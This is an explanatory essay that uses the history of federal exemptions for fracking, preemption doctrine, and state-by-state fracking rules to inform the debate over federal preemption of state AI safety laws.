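# Federal preemption and state experimentation: the fracking record and the fight over state AI safety laws

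## Fracking, preemption and the dispute over AI laws

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and natural gas from rock too dense to release them unaided. Between 2000 and 2015 it grew from a marginal technique to the source of about half of American oil and two thirds of American gas. Congress exempted it from parts of federal environmental law, which left most of its regulation to the states. A number of states then stopped their own towns from banning it. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government displaces the law of a lower one. Since 2025 there has also been a dispute over whether Congress or the President may preempt the artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws that some states have passed. Opponents of preempting these laws say the country learns from letting states try different rules. Fracking is a recent case in which states did so, and researchers have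 had time to study the consequences.

### The technique and its spread

A fracked well starts out like any other. The crew drills straight down, often through layers that hold drinking water, and lines the hole with casing and cement to seal those layers off. In a modern shale well, the drill then curves sideways and runs through the layer that holds the oil or gas for a few hundred feet to several miles. Fracturing begins after the drilling is done, when pumps force water, sand and chemicals down the hole hard enough to crack the rock. When the pressure comes off, the grains of sand (the "proppant") keep the cracks from closing, and oil or gas flows through them into the well and up to the surface.

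The Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing and Safe Drinking Water Act Regulatory Issues* cites industry estimates that from under 30% to over 70% of the injected fluid comes back to the surface. A single well may take from 500,000 to more than 10 million gallons of water. Operators have typically disposed of the returned fluid by injecting it into other deep wells.

The method combines two older techniques. Engineers began fracturing rock in the 1940s to revive declining oil wells, and horizontal drilling is nearly a century old, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hydraulically fractured horizontal wells account for most new oil and natural gas* (2018). A horizontal well touches far more of the producing rock than a vertical one, so it yields more, though it costs more. Horizontal wells also use less land. A square mile of shale might need 16 vertical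 wells, each on its own pad, but as few as four horizontal wells drilled from one pad can replace them.

In 2000, about 23,000 fracked wells produced 102,000 barrels of oil a day, less than 2% of the U.S. total, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hydraulic fracturing accounts for about half of current U.S. crude oil production* (2016). By 2015, an estimated 300,000 fracked wells produced more than 4.3 million barrels a day, about 50% of the total. Fracked wells' share of natural gas production rose from under 7% to about 67% over the same years, according to the agency's *Hydraulically fractured wells provide two-thirds of U.S. natural gas production* (2016). In 2023, about 64% of U.S. crude came from "tight" rock such as shale, according to the agency, but this share is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, which count oil from fracked wells.

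The new oil came mainly from Texas, North Dakota and Montana, and much of the new gas from the Appalachian states. The amount of money at stake in fracking regulation therefore ranged from a great deal in some states to almost none in others.

Engineers use "fracking" to mean only the high-pressure injection, but many other people use it for everything that surrounds a shale well, including the drilling, the spills and the wastewater. The difference matters in law. The Congressional Research Service reports that where regulators confirmed contaminated groundwater, they usually blamed faulty casing and cement, other problems in running the well, or accidents at the surface. A statute that exempts or forbids "hydraulic fracturing" in the engineers' sense may not cover those problems.

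### How one government displaces another's law

The United States has a federal government, fifty states, and tens of thousands of counties, cities and towns. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists. States have a general power to govern for health, safety and welfare, known as the police power. The Constitution does not mention cities or counties, which exist under state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a legal primer for Congress, recounts that the Supreme Court has called local governments "convenient agencies" through which a state exercises its own power.

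The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. If Congress requires every portable heater to carry a red warning label and a state requires the label to be yellow, a judge in that state must apply the federal rule.

Preemption is express when the higher law states it. If the heater statute adds that no state may make rules about heater labels, every state label law falls, even one that is consistent with the federal statute. Preemption is implied when the text doesn't mention it but a court infers it, either because Congress meant to occupy the whole field or because the two laws conflict. If Congress has a federal agency approve each heater's design, inspect each factory and license each seller, a court might conclude that Congress meant to occupy the field, and even a state rule that copied the federal one would then fall.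 The Supreme Court's example of a conflict is a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids selling any with less than 8%, so that no seller can obey both.

Courts also find a conflict when someone can obey both laws but the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose. This is the most contested branch of the doctrine because judges have to decide what that purpose was. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects it altogether because he holds that purposes absent from a statute's text are not law. All these inferences are subject to a presumption that Congress does not displace the states' police power unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Adkins and colleagues show that the Court has applied the presumption inconsistently and has sometimes decided preemption cases without mentioning it.

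How much state law is preempted depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose federal law requires a heater to switch itself off within ten seconds of tipping over. If that is a floor, a state may require five seconds but may not allow twenty. If it is a ceiling, the state may not require five seconds either. Congress does not always make clear which it means. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a federal car-safety standard that let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. It held that an injured driver could not sue under state law over the lack of an airbag, because such suits would defeat the federal aim of gradually introducing a "variety and mix" of devices.

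The car-safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause, a provision that lists the lower-level laws a preemptive statute leaves in force. It said that meeting the federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law judges develop through cases. The Court relied on the clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt the driver's suit, but found the suit impliedly preempted anyway. State laws of general application, such as those on fraud or negligence, tend to withstand preemption challenges better than laws that single out an industry. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), the Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines, though federal law occupied the field of interstate wholesale gas, because the antitrust statute applied to all businesses rather than targeting gas companies.

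States preempt local law in much the same way. Many states grant their cities or counties home rule, the power to govern local matters without specific permission. A home-rule city could forbid portable heaters in rented basements, whereas a city without home rule would first need a state statute that allowed it. State law may still preempt a home-rule city's law. If the state later adopts a heater code, a court may have to decide whether the code displaces the basement rule, expressly or by implication.

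### Exemption and preemption

A statutory exemption takes an activity out of a federal regulatory law without addressing what states may do. Congress gave fracking this kind of exemption in 2005. The Safe Drinking Water Act regulates "underground injection", and since then the Act's definition of that term has excluded fracking unless the fluid contains diesel fuel. The change took authority away from the federal Environmental Protection Agency but not from the states. The Act had never stopped states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, and a clause in the U.S. Code preserves the authority of states and their political subdivisions over underground injection.

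An oil company might still argue that Congress showed it wanted no rule at all when it removed the federal one. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). During the 1973 oil crisis, Congress ordered the President to control petroleum prices and preempted conflicting state controls. The President's authority expired in 1981. In 1986 Puerto Rico, which preemption law treats like a state, capped sellers' profit margins and barred wholesalers from passing a new tax on to retailers. Oil companies sued, arguing that Congress had replaced price control with a free market that Puerto Rico had to respect, and the lower courts agreed.

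The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Members of Congress may well have wanted a free market, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, but "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws." Borrowing an image from the government's brief, he said that repeal had not left behind "a preemptive grin without a statutory cat." The opinion still allowed courts to infer that states must leave part of a field unregulated when Congress regulates the field comprehensively and deliberately leaves that part uncontrolled. The Court had reached that result two years earlier for certain purchases of natural gas, which Congress had removed from a federal regulator's jurisdiction while keeping the larger scheme in place.

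Whether a federal rule exists and whether states may act are therefore separate matters, and they combine in four ways.

| | States free to act | States barred |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | Wastewater injection wells: a federal minimum, with stricter state rules allowed | Nuclear plant safety: federal rules only |
| No federal rule | Fracking since 2005, apart from diesel; gasoline prices after 1981 | Airline fares after deregulation; the ten-year ban on state AI regulation proposed in 2025 |

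The combination in the bottom right corner is unusual. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found that it typically replaced the state laws it displaced with a substantive federal rule. Airlines are a partial exception, because in 1978 Congress cut back federal regulation of the industry while barring states from making rules on "rates, routes, or services". The airline law met the standard the Court later set in *Isla Petroleum* because Congress wrote the bar on states into the text.

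Even an explicit federal bar on state AI laws may not survive in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade most states to authorize sports gambling. The Court held that Congress may preempt state law when it regulates private actors, but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) explains the reasoning. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress cannot bar states from a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. That may overstate the obstacle, since the Court itself defended the airline law in *Murphy* because it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of state rules on fares and routes. A bar on state AI laws would probably have a better chance if Congress wrote it as a right for AI companies rather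 than a command to the states.

In *Nothing is Real*, an article written with state climate laws in mind, Glicksman (2007) argued that when Congress chooses not to regulate, it should leave states free to do so, except where a state's rules would unfairly burden other states or where federal policy works best with no regulation at all. Supporters of airline deregulation thought that fares fell under the second exception.

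### States as laboratories

The best-known argument for leaving states free to experiment comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required ice manufacturers to obtain a license, which the state could refuse if existing sellers already met the demand. When Liebmann started building a plant without one, a licensed competitor sued him. The Supreme Court sided with Liebmann and held the licensing rule unconstitutional. In his dissent, Brandeis called it a happy feature of the federal system that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose ..." and try out new policies without risk to the rest of the country. He was objecting to judges who used the Constitution to stop a state's experiment, and the case did not involve an act of Congress. But the laboratory image extends easily to preemption, which can also stop a state's experiment.

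To learn from a state's policy, researchers need comparable places that live under different rules at the same time. These are hard to find because states choose their rules for reasons that can also affect the results. If the states that ban fracking are the ones with little gas, differences between their water and that of Texas will reflect geology as much as law.

Someone also has to measure a policy's results, preferably starting before the policy takes effect. Fracking shows how easily this fails. The Congressional Research Service says investigators struggled to trace polluted groundwater to its source partly because of a lack of tests on nearby water wells before drilling began and trade secrecy around some of the chemicals.

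Other governments also have to be able to copy what worked or avoid what did not. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, car makers had treated California as a special case, but they began asking for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules and allowed only California to seek a waiver.

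Preemption mostly affects whether states can try different rules and copy one another's. A federal floor lets states experiment with stricter rules, while a ceiling prevents it. A federal exemption like the one for fracking leaves states the most room to experiment, but it doesn't require anyone to measure anything.

Supporters of preemption argue that state experiments burden companies that sell one product nationwide, because they may have to meet many different sets of requirements. Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that the case for a single rule grows stronger as markets become more national and economies of scale larger. Brandeis's phrase about the rest of the country also depends on the assumption that a state's law mostly affects that state, which was fair for an ice plant in Oklahoma.

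### What is in dispute about AI

States including California and New York have passed safety laws for developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The dispute is over whether the federal government may displace such laws, how it may do so, and whether it must replace them with its own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and House Republicans later failed to add the moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. President Trump, who had declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", then issued an executive order in December 2025. Under that order, the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the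 Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group. The administration has also kept asking Congress to act. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) describes a White House plan, released in March, for a federal framework that would override state AI laws while keeping some safeguards.

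## How fracking left the federal environmental statutes

Congress exempted fracking from the Safe Drinking Water Act in 2005. Until then, federal rules under the Act had applied to only one kind of fracked well in one state, Alabama, and only since 2000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had resisted regulating even those wells until a court ordered it to. The exemption therefore mostly kept federal regulation from starting. Most of the other federal gaps that critics list alongside it are decades older and apply to oil and gas production in general.

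### The injection program

Part of the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 regulates the injection of fluids underground. EPA sets minimum requirements, a state that meets them can run its own program, and EPA runs the program everywhere else. Nobody may inject without a permit or a rule that allows it, and a permit applicant must satisfy the regulator that the injection "will not endanger drinking water sources".

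The statute defines "endanger" broadly, as EPA (2004) explains in its study of fracking in coal beds. Injection endangers a source if it may put a contaminant into groundwater that supplies, or could reasonably be expected to supply, a public water system, and if the contaminant may cause that system to violate a national standard or may otherwise harm people's health. Regulators can therefore act before contamination happens. They also protect aquifers that no one drinks from yet, including ones up to twenty times saltier than the water people usually drink untreated. But the Congressional Research Service notes some doubt about whether the test protects groundwater that feeds only private wells, because the test refers to public systems.

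From the start, the Safe Drinking Water Act has barred EPA from imposing requirements that impede the injection of oilfield brine, or injection that pushes more oil out of an aging field, unless those requirements are essential to protect drinking water. In 1980 Congress made it easier for states to win approval for their oil and gas injection programs. Under section 1425 of the Act, a state can show that its program is "effective" instead of matching EPA's detailed regulations.

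EPA classifies injection wells that serve oil and gas production as Class II, and there were about 172,000 of them in 2015. A new Class II well needs a permit, casing and cement that keep fluid out of drinking water, a limit on injection pressure, and a pressure test at least every five years. EPA wrote these requirements for wells that inject for years, but a fracking crew injects for only a few hours, after which the well produces oil or gas.

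### The Alabama cases

For two decades EPA relied on that difference and did not regulate fracking. During that time, companies in Alabama drilled several thousand wells into coal beds to extract methane and fracked the coal to make the gas flow. Coal beds are often much shallower than shale, and many lie inside aquifers that qualify as drinking water sources.

In 1994 the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF), an environmental group, asked EPA to withdraw its approval of Alabama's injection program because the state did not regulate this fracking. Two LEAF members said a nearby fracking job had spoiled their well water. EPA disputed that and denied the petition in 1995. It said that the Act covered only wells whose "principal function" was to put fluid underground, and that these wells were mainly for producing methane.

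The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia rejected this reading in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1997). The Act defined underground injection as "the subsurface emplacement of fluids by well injection", and the judges thought fracking obviously met that definition. They pointed out that Congress had told EPA to regulate injection, not "injection wells", so the well's main use did not matter. EPA also cited a remark in the 1974 House debate that the program was not much concerned with drilling. The court answered that fracking is not drilling, because it happens after the crew has built the well.

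The ruling concerned only coalbed methane in Alabama, but its reasoning applied to any fracked well. By 1999 Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama was backing a bill to reverse it. LEAF had to obtain a second court order that year before EPA began proceedings against Alabama's program. The state then wrote fracking rules and applied through the easier route for approval, which EPA granted in January 2000.

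LEAF sued again. In the second *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the court let EPA use the easier route because fracking was at least related to the kinds of oil and gas injection that section 1425 covers. But EPA had also called the fracked wells "Class II-like" to exempt them from some Class II requirements. The court said that the regulations had five classes and "Class II-like" was not one of them. It said the wells were plainly Class II, so EPA had to decide whether Alabama's rules met the Class II requirements.

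In *State of Alabama; Underground Injection Control Program Revision; Response to Court Remand* (2004), EPA responded that a program approved as effective under section 1425 met the Class II requirements by definition. Yet Alabama let companies inject fracking fluid directly into drinking water sources, provided the fluid did not cause a violation of a drinking water standard or otherwise harm health. One commenter objected that federal standards existed for only four of the 50 fluid ingredients it had identified in Alabama. An operator could therefore certify that its fluid met every standard without anyone having assessed most of its ingredients.

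The only evidence of how federal regulation of fracking under the Act affected the industry comes from Alabama. The state required approval before each job, banned diesel in the fluid and prohibited fracking at depths shallower than 399 feet. Operators bought tap water from cities to make sure their fluid met the standards. Drilling continued, and the number of permits for coalbed wells rose in the years after the rules took effect. The Congressional Research Service cautions that nobody knows how many wells companies would have drilled without the rules. A shale job uses far more water than a coalbed job, so buying tap water for millions of gallons of shale fluid would have been a much greater burden.

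### The 2004 study and the diesel agreement

After the 1997 ruling, EPA began to study whether fracking in coal beds threatened drinking water. Its staff and contractors reviewed more than 200 publications, interviewed about 50 people in industry and government, and heard from about 40 citizens and groups worried about their wells. The agency found that 10 of the 11 main coal basins lay at least partly within drinking water sources, and that companies sometimes injected worrying chemicals directly into those sources. But in June 2004 it concluded that the practice "poses little or no threat" and needed no further study. It had found no confirmed case of a well contaminated by the injected fluid, and it reasoned that producers pump much of the fluid back out with groundwater and that dilution and other natural processes weaken what remains.

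Diesel was the exception. Some companies used it because it carries more of the gel that moves sand into the cracks, but it contains benzene and related compounds that the Act regulates. In December 2003, Halliburton, Schlumberger and BJ Services, which together performed about 95% of the country's fracking jobs, agreed to stop using diesel when they fracked coal beds inside drinking water sources. The agreement was voluntary and did not cover other kinds of wells. EPA had no way to enforce it or monitor the companies, according to High Country News' *Conscientious Objectors*.

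Weston Wilson, an engineer who had worked at EPA for about thirty years, criticized the study in an 18-page letter to the agency's inspector general and members of Congress. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Findings on Hydraulic Fracturing Deemed "Unsupportable"* (2006), he called the conclusions unsupportable and said that five of the seven outside reviewers appeared to have conflicts of interest. He wanted EPA to collect field data before deciding. The Cadmus Group, the contractor that did much of the work, had written in a draft that measuring the risk would require monitoring and more information from industry, according to Inside Climate News' *Working Draft Document of EPA Hydraulic Fracturing Report*. Some Cadmus staff later asked EPA to remove their names. Inside Climate News' page for the *EPA Administrator Christine Todd Whitman Fracking Memo to Vice President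 Dick Cheney* cites a March 2004 EPA agenda that included the task "Soften conclusions". That phrase proves little, because it is unclear which conclusions EPA meant to soften or in which direction.

The study's description of its methods is more damaging than the agenda. EPA acknowledged that researchers had published very little on what happens to fracking fluid underground, so the lack of confirmed cases of contamination was weak evidence of safety. The study also examined coalbed wells rather than the shale wells that soon spread across the country. EPA chose coal beds partly because they lie close to drinking water, which made them a hard test in one respect. But a typical coalbed job used about 57,500 gallons of fluid, a small fraction of what a shale well takes. The study did not examine the wastewater from any of these wells.

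Defenders of leaving fracking to the states could also point to the states' experience, whatever the study found. Oil and gas states had supervised drilling for decades and already had rules on casing and cement. When EPA asked for comments on its Alabama decision in 2004, all but one of the commenters supported it, and one wrote that states had overseen the fracking of nearly a million wells without a single case of groundwater harm. EPA recorded the claim without checking it. The claim probably reflects what state agencies had confirmed, but they had few earlier water tests for comparison, and it left out faulty casing and surface spills.

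### Section 322

Congress settled the matter in August 2005 by enacting the exemption as section 322 of the Energy Policy Act. It covers "fluids or propping agents (other than diesel fuels)" that companies inject in fracking for oil, gas or geothermal energy. Both chambers voted on the energy bill as a whole, 275 to 156 in the House and 74 to 26 in the Senate, so the totals do not show how many members supported the exemption. Critics call the exemption the "Halliburton loophole", after the company Vice President Dick Cheney led before taking office. His energy task force had promoted fracking in 2001.

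The section went well beyond the evidence EPA had gathered. The 2004 study was about coalbed methane, but the exemption covered every kind of oil and gas well, just as shale drilling was taking off. Congress did not set an end date or require EPA to revisit the question. Benjamin Grumbles, who ran EPA's water office at the time, later called the study "a snapshot in time". In ProPublica's *Former Bush EPA Official Says Fracking Exemption Went Too Far*, he said the agency had urged Congress to ensure that any exemption was not perpetual.

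The exemption was narrow in another respect. A company that pumps its fracking wastewater down a disposal well still needs a Class II permit. EPA also kept its emergency power under the Act to step in when contamination threatens people's health. It used that power in 2010 to issue an order against Range Resources, a gas company drilling in Parker County, Texas, and withdrew the order in 2012.

The diesel exception had little practical effect for years. Congress did not define "diesel fuels", and EPA took no official position on how to apply the exception until 2010, when it posted a notice on its website that fracking with diesel required a permit. In January 2011, Democrats on the House energy committee reported that companies had injected about 32 million gallons of diesel, or fluid containing it, between 2005 and 2009. They could find no permits for these injections. EPA issued its final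 guidance in February 2014. It listed five types of petroleum product that count as diesel and set no minimum amount, so even a trace triggers the permit requirement. By mid-2015 EPA had received no applications, according to the Congressional Research Service. This could mean that companies had stopped using diesel to avoid the permit, or that some were ignoring the rule as they had before.

### The older gaps

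Section 322 is the only federal exemption that names hydraulic fracturing. The others apply to oil and gas production generally, and Congress or EPA created most of them before companies could produce shale gas on a large scale.

| Federal program | Who created the gap, and when |
|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Congress provisionally in 1980; EPA in 1988 |
| Superfund cleanup liability | Congress in 1980 |
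| Toxic release reporting | Congress in 1986, by covering only manufacturers; EPA later left wells out |
| Stormwater permits | Congress in 1987, extended in 2005 |
| Toxic air pollution | Congress in 1990 |
| Environmental review | Congress in 2005, for some wells on federal land |

The hazardous waste gap matters because wells produce so much waste. Federal law makes companies track hazardous waste from its creation to its disposal. In 1980 Congress suspended these rules for drilling fluids, the water that comes up with oil and gas, and other production waste until EPA had studied the waste. The Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing* describes how the pause became permanent. EPA told Congress in 1987 that existing regulation was generally adequate, despite gaps in certain states, and that treating the waste as hazardous would do substantial economic harm. In 1988 it decided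 not to regulate the waste as hazardous. EPA cannot reverse that decision alone, because under the 1980 amendment any hazardous waste rules for this waste would need an act of Congress to take effect.

Under the exemption, a barrel of unused fracking fluid may count as hazardous waste if it is toxic enough, but the same fluid is exempt once it has been down a well and come back up, even if it has picked up heavy metals underground. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned EPA in 2010 to end the exemption, arguing that both the industry and the evidence of harm had grown since 1988. EPA has not ended it, and in 2019 it also declined to write new federal standards for oil and gas waste as ordinary solid waste, leaving regulation to the states.

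Superfund is the federal law that makes companies pay to clean up hazardous substances. In 1980, Congress excluded crude oil and natural gas from the law's definition of those substances. The exclusion covers only the oil and gas themselves, so a company that spills toxic fracking chemicals can still be liable. A second provision gives companies more protection by exempting from liability any "federally permitted release", which Congress defined to include injection that state law authorizes for producing oil or gas. A state's permission can therefore protect a company from a federal cleanup bill, though not from other lawsuits. EPA still used its Superfund powers to investigate well water in Dimock, Pennsylvania, and Pavillion, Wyoming.

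Factories that handle large amounts of certain toxic chemicals must report each year how much they release, and EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress applied the duty to manufacturers in 1986 and let EPA add other industries. EPA added several in 1997 but left out oil and gas extraction. Environmental groups petitioned EPA to add it in 2012, and in 2021 EPA added natural gas processing plants but not wells. Many well sites would be exempt even if EPA added them, because the duty applies only to facilities with the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees.

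The Clean Water Act usually requires a permit for rain runoff from building sites, which can carry mud and chemicals into streams. In 1987 Congress exempted oil and gas operations from this requirement as long as the runoff had not touched contaminants such as raw materials or waste. In 2005 the Energy Policy Act extended the exemption to the construction of well pads and access roads. EPA then tried to exempt runoff that carried only sediment, even where it polluted a stream, but a federal appeals court struck down that rule in 2008.

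The Clean Air Act's strictest controls on toxic air pollutants apply to a "major source", one that can emit 10 tons a year of a single pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. For most industries, regulators add up all the emissions from a site. In 1990 Congress barred them from adding the emissions of one oil or gas well and its equipment to those of other wells, so a field of many small wells may never reach the threshold. Congress also limited EPA's power to regulate the smaller wells as a group outside large metropolitan areas.

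Environmental review starts out narrower than the other programs. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their own decisions, so it seldom applies to a well on private land. On federal land, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 presumes that several types of well need no new review, including some that disturb less than five acres. The presumption covers individual wells, not the decision to lease land. In 2013 a federal court held that the Bureau of Land Management had broken the law by leasing about 2,700 acres in California without properly studying what fracking there might do.

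### What stayed federal

The Clean Water Act still forbids companies to discharge wastewater from onshore wells directly into rivers, with some exceptions. For years, though, no national standard covered companies that sent the waste to city sewage plants, which generally cannot remove the salt before releasing the water into rivers. EPA banned this practice for shale and other unconventional wells in June 2016. States had already stopped approving such shipments, so the rule mainly kept them from resuming.

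Federal regulation of air pollution from wells grew after 2005. Environmental groups sued EPA in 2009 for failing to update its oil and gas standards every eight years, as the Clean Air Act requires. The settlement led EPA to issue its first air rules for fracked gas wells in 2012. After fracking, gas rushes out of the well with the returning fluid. Operators used to burn this gas or let it escape, but from January 2015 they had to capture it at most new gas wells, which cuts pollution and gives them more gas to sell. In 2016 EPA extended the rules to fracked oil wells and set the first federal limits on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from new wells and equipment.

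These rules have since changed with each administration. EPA repealed the methane limits in 2020, and Congress restored them in 2021 by voiding the repeal. In 2024 EPA tightened the standards and, for the first time, required states to limit methane from existing wells. Under President Trump, the agency began reconsidering those rules in 2025 and postponed several deadlines, which gave states until January 2027 to submit their plans. At the start of 2026 the 2024 standards were still law, but important parts had not yet taken effect. Congress also created a fee on excess methane in 2022 but in 2025 delayed it until 2034.

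### The federal lands rule

The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, leases the oil and gas beneath about 700 million acres. In March 2015 it issued a fracking rule for federal and tribal land. The rule would have required operators to show that the cement around their wells was sound, generally store returned fluid in tanks instead of open pits, and disclose their chemicals. The Bureau relied on older statutes that let it manage public land and set terms for the companies that lease it.

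Industry groups, Wyoming and three other states sued, and the Ute Indian Tribe joined them. Judge Scott Skavdahl of the federal district court in Wyoming blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in June 2016. He reasoned that only the Safe Drinking Water Act had given a federal agency specific authority over fracking, and that Congress had removed that authority in 2005. He concluded that Congress could not have meant another agency to regulate fracking under general statutes that never mention it.

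The government appealed, and there was a serious case against the ruling. Section 322 changed a definition in one statute and did not mention the Bureau or public land. A landowner's power to set conditions for its tenants also differs from a regulator's power over a whole industry. Skavdahl treated an exemption from one law as evidence of a wider prohibition, much as the oil companies in *Isla Petroleum* had asked the Supreme Court to do. The comparison is imperfect because that case was about whether states could act, and states, unlike federal agencies, do not need authority from Congress to regulate.

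The appeals court never decided who was right. President Trump took office in January 2017, and the Bureau proposed to withdraw the rule while the appeal was pending. In September 2017 the Tenth Circuit held that the dispute was no longer fit to decide. It vacated Skavdahl's ruling and ordered the case dismissed, so the ruling no longer has legal force. The Bureau rescinded the rule that December, saying state regulations had made it unnecessary. California and environmental groups challenged the rescission, but a federal judge upheld it in 2020. No later administration has revived the rule.

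### Attempts at repeal

The Fracturing Responsibility and Awareness of Chemicals (FRAC) Act, introduced in 2009, would have repealed section 322 and required companies to disclose their fracking chemicals. It died in committee, although Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. Its sponsors tried again in later Congresses, including in 2015. A separate bill that year would have prohibited fracking unless companies tested nearby groundwater before, during and after the work. None of these bills became law, and the exemption remained in place through 2021 and 2022, when Democrats again held both chambers and the presidency.

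Supporters of repeal argued that federal rules would help most in states with weak protections. Opponents said companies would need two sets of permits and regulators would need more staff. Repeal would also have shifted power to federal officials and citizens, which alarmed the industry. In 2015 EPA ran the Class II program in Pennsylvania, one of the largest gas-producing states, so federal officials might have had to approve fracking there directly. The Act also lets citizens sue over violations, which state oil and gas laws may not allow.

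The case for repeal also grew weaker as states acted. By February 2015, 27 states required some disclosure of fracking chemicals, a main aim of the FRAC Act, and many producing states had revised their rules for building wells. The Congressional Research Service also noted that regulating injection would not prevent most contamination if it came from spills and wastewater at the surface. New evidence did not change the outcome in Congress. When EPA published its much larger national assessment in December 2016, it dropped the draft's statement that fracking had not led to "widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water (APM Reports 2016). The following month Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, and Trump had promised to deregulate fracking further.

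## What the states did with the power left to them

Because Congress kept the exemption, the rules for a fracked well still depend mostly on which state it is in. Some states rewrote their oil and gas laws as drilling spread, while others relied on rules written decades earlier. Most of the states that banned fracking had little oil or gas to extract this way, though New York was the main exception.

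### How far the rules differed

*The State of State Shale Gas Regulation* (Richardson, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2013) compares 31 states that had shale gas or might have it. The researchers, working for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, read each state's statutes, regulations and permit documents as of March 2013 and recorded how the state handled 25 subjects, such as how far a well must be from a house. Their statistics cover 27 states and 20 subjects, because they left out four states without gas wells and five subjects that were hard to compare.

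The average state regulated about 16 of the 20 subjects. West Virginia regulated all of them, while California and Virginia regulated ten. The researchers also credited New York with all 20, but only because they counted draft rules from 2011 that never took effect.

States agreed most about the outermost steel casing, which 28 of the 31 states required companies to cement all the way to the surface. They agreed less about how far below the groundwater it had to reach. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended at least 100 feet, but only four states required that much. Other numerical limits varied even more.

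| Subject | States with a numerical limit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Casing depth below fresh groundwater | 15 | 30 to 120 feet |
| Distance from buildings | 20 | 100 to 1,000 feet |
| Distance from municipal water supplies | 9 | 50 to 2,000 feet |
| Thickness of liners in waste pits | 11 | 0.01 to 0.04 inches |

Ten states required closed tanks for at least some wastewater, while 16 apparently let companies keep any of it in open pits. All but North Carolina allowed companies to inject wastewater underground. Twenty-three states did not require anyone to test nearby water wells before drilling.

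To compare strictness across different rules, the researchers gave the weakest numerical limit on each subject a score of 0 and the strictest a 1. If the required distance from buildings ranges from 100 to 625 feet, a state that requires 500 feet scores (500 − 100) / (625 − 100), or 0.76. A state's overall score is its average across subjects, which depends heavily on how one treats subjects the state does not regulate. Montana came first with 96% when the researchers ignored those subjects, but fell to 44% when they counted each as a zero. With the zeros included, Maryland was strictest at 74% and Virginia weakest at 13%. Pennsylvania scored 57%, Texas 52% and Oklahoma 42%.

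These scores describe written rules. The researchers had no data on enforcement, pollution, or what officials demanded when they set terms permit by permit.

### What predicted strictness

Richardson and colleagues tested 48 characteristics of states and found only limited evidence that fracking rules follow local conditions. This weakens a common defense of leaving fracking to the states, which is that rules should differ because geology and water supplies do. States with more gas wells regulated more subjects. States that relied more on groundwater tended to have stricter rules to protect it, as defenders of state regulation would expect. But most of the environmental differences the researchers tested, along with population and party politics, showed no clear link to the rules. Their best models explained less than 30% of the variation in how many subjects states regulated and at most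 17% of the variation in strictness. Some of the links may be due to chance, since the researchers tested so many characteristics and accepted results at the 90% confidence level.

In *What lessons can hydraulic fracturing teach CCS about social acceptance?*, MIT researchers Wolff and Herzog (2014) used the same scores to study whether experience with oil and gas made states stricter. They wanted lessons for carbon capture and storage (CCS), which also involves injecting fluid deep underground. They divided the states into two groups by their oil production between 1989 and 2000. The average score was about 45% in both groups, but scores varied less in the more experienced group (28% to 59%) than in the other (13% to 74%). Three other measures of experience, including the industry's share of the state's workforce, gave the same pattern.

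Wolff and Herzog suggest that experienced states had settled into a balance between state and local control. A simpler explanation may be that states with few wells face less pressure to move toward the middle, because a strict rule there blocks little drilling and a weak one does little damage. Maryland and Virginia, at the two extremes, were both minor producers.

### Pennsylvania: drilling first

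Early in 2008, the price companies paid for drilling rights in Pennsylvania jumped from $300 an acre to $2,100. Drilling increased almost fivefold over the next two years, according to Wolff and Herzog. The state's geology makes underground injection difficult, so companies sent much of their wastewater to treatment plants. In April 2011 the state asked the companies to stop using 15 of these plants, and they agreed.

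Pennsylvania's legislature rewrote the state's oil and gas law in February 2012. The statute, Act 13, raised the minimum distance between a fracked well and a building or water well from 200 feet to 500, and the minimum distance from a stream from 100 feet to 300. It let counties impose a fee on each well, whereas most other gas states taxed production. It also restricted towns' zoning powers, but the state supreme court struck down those restrictions in 2013.

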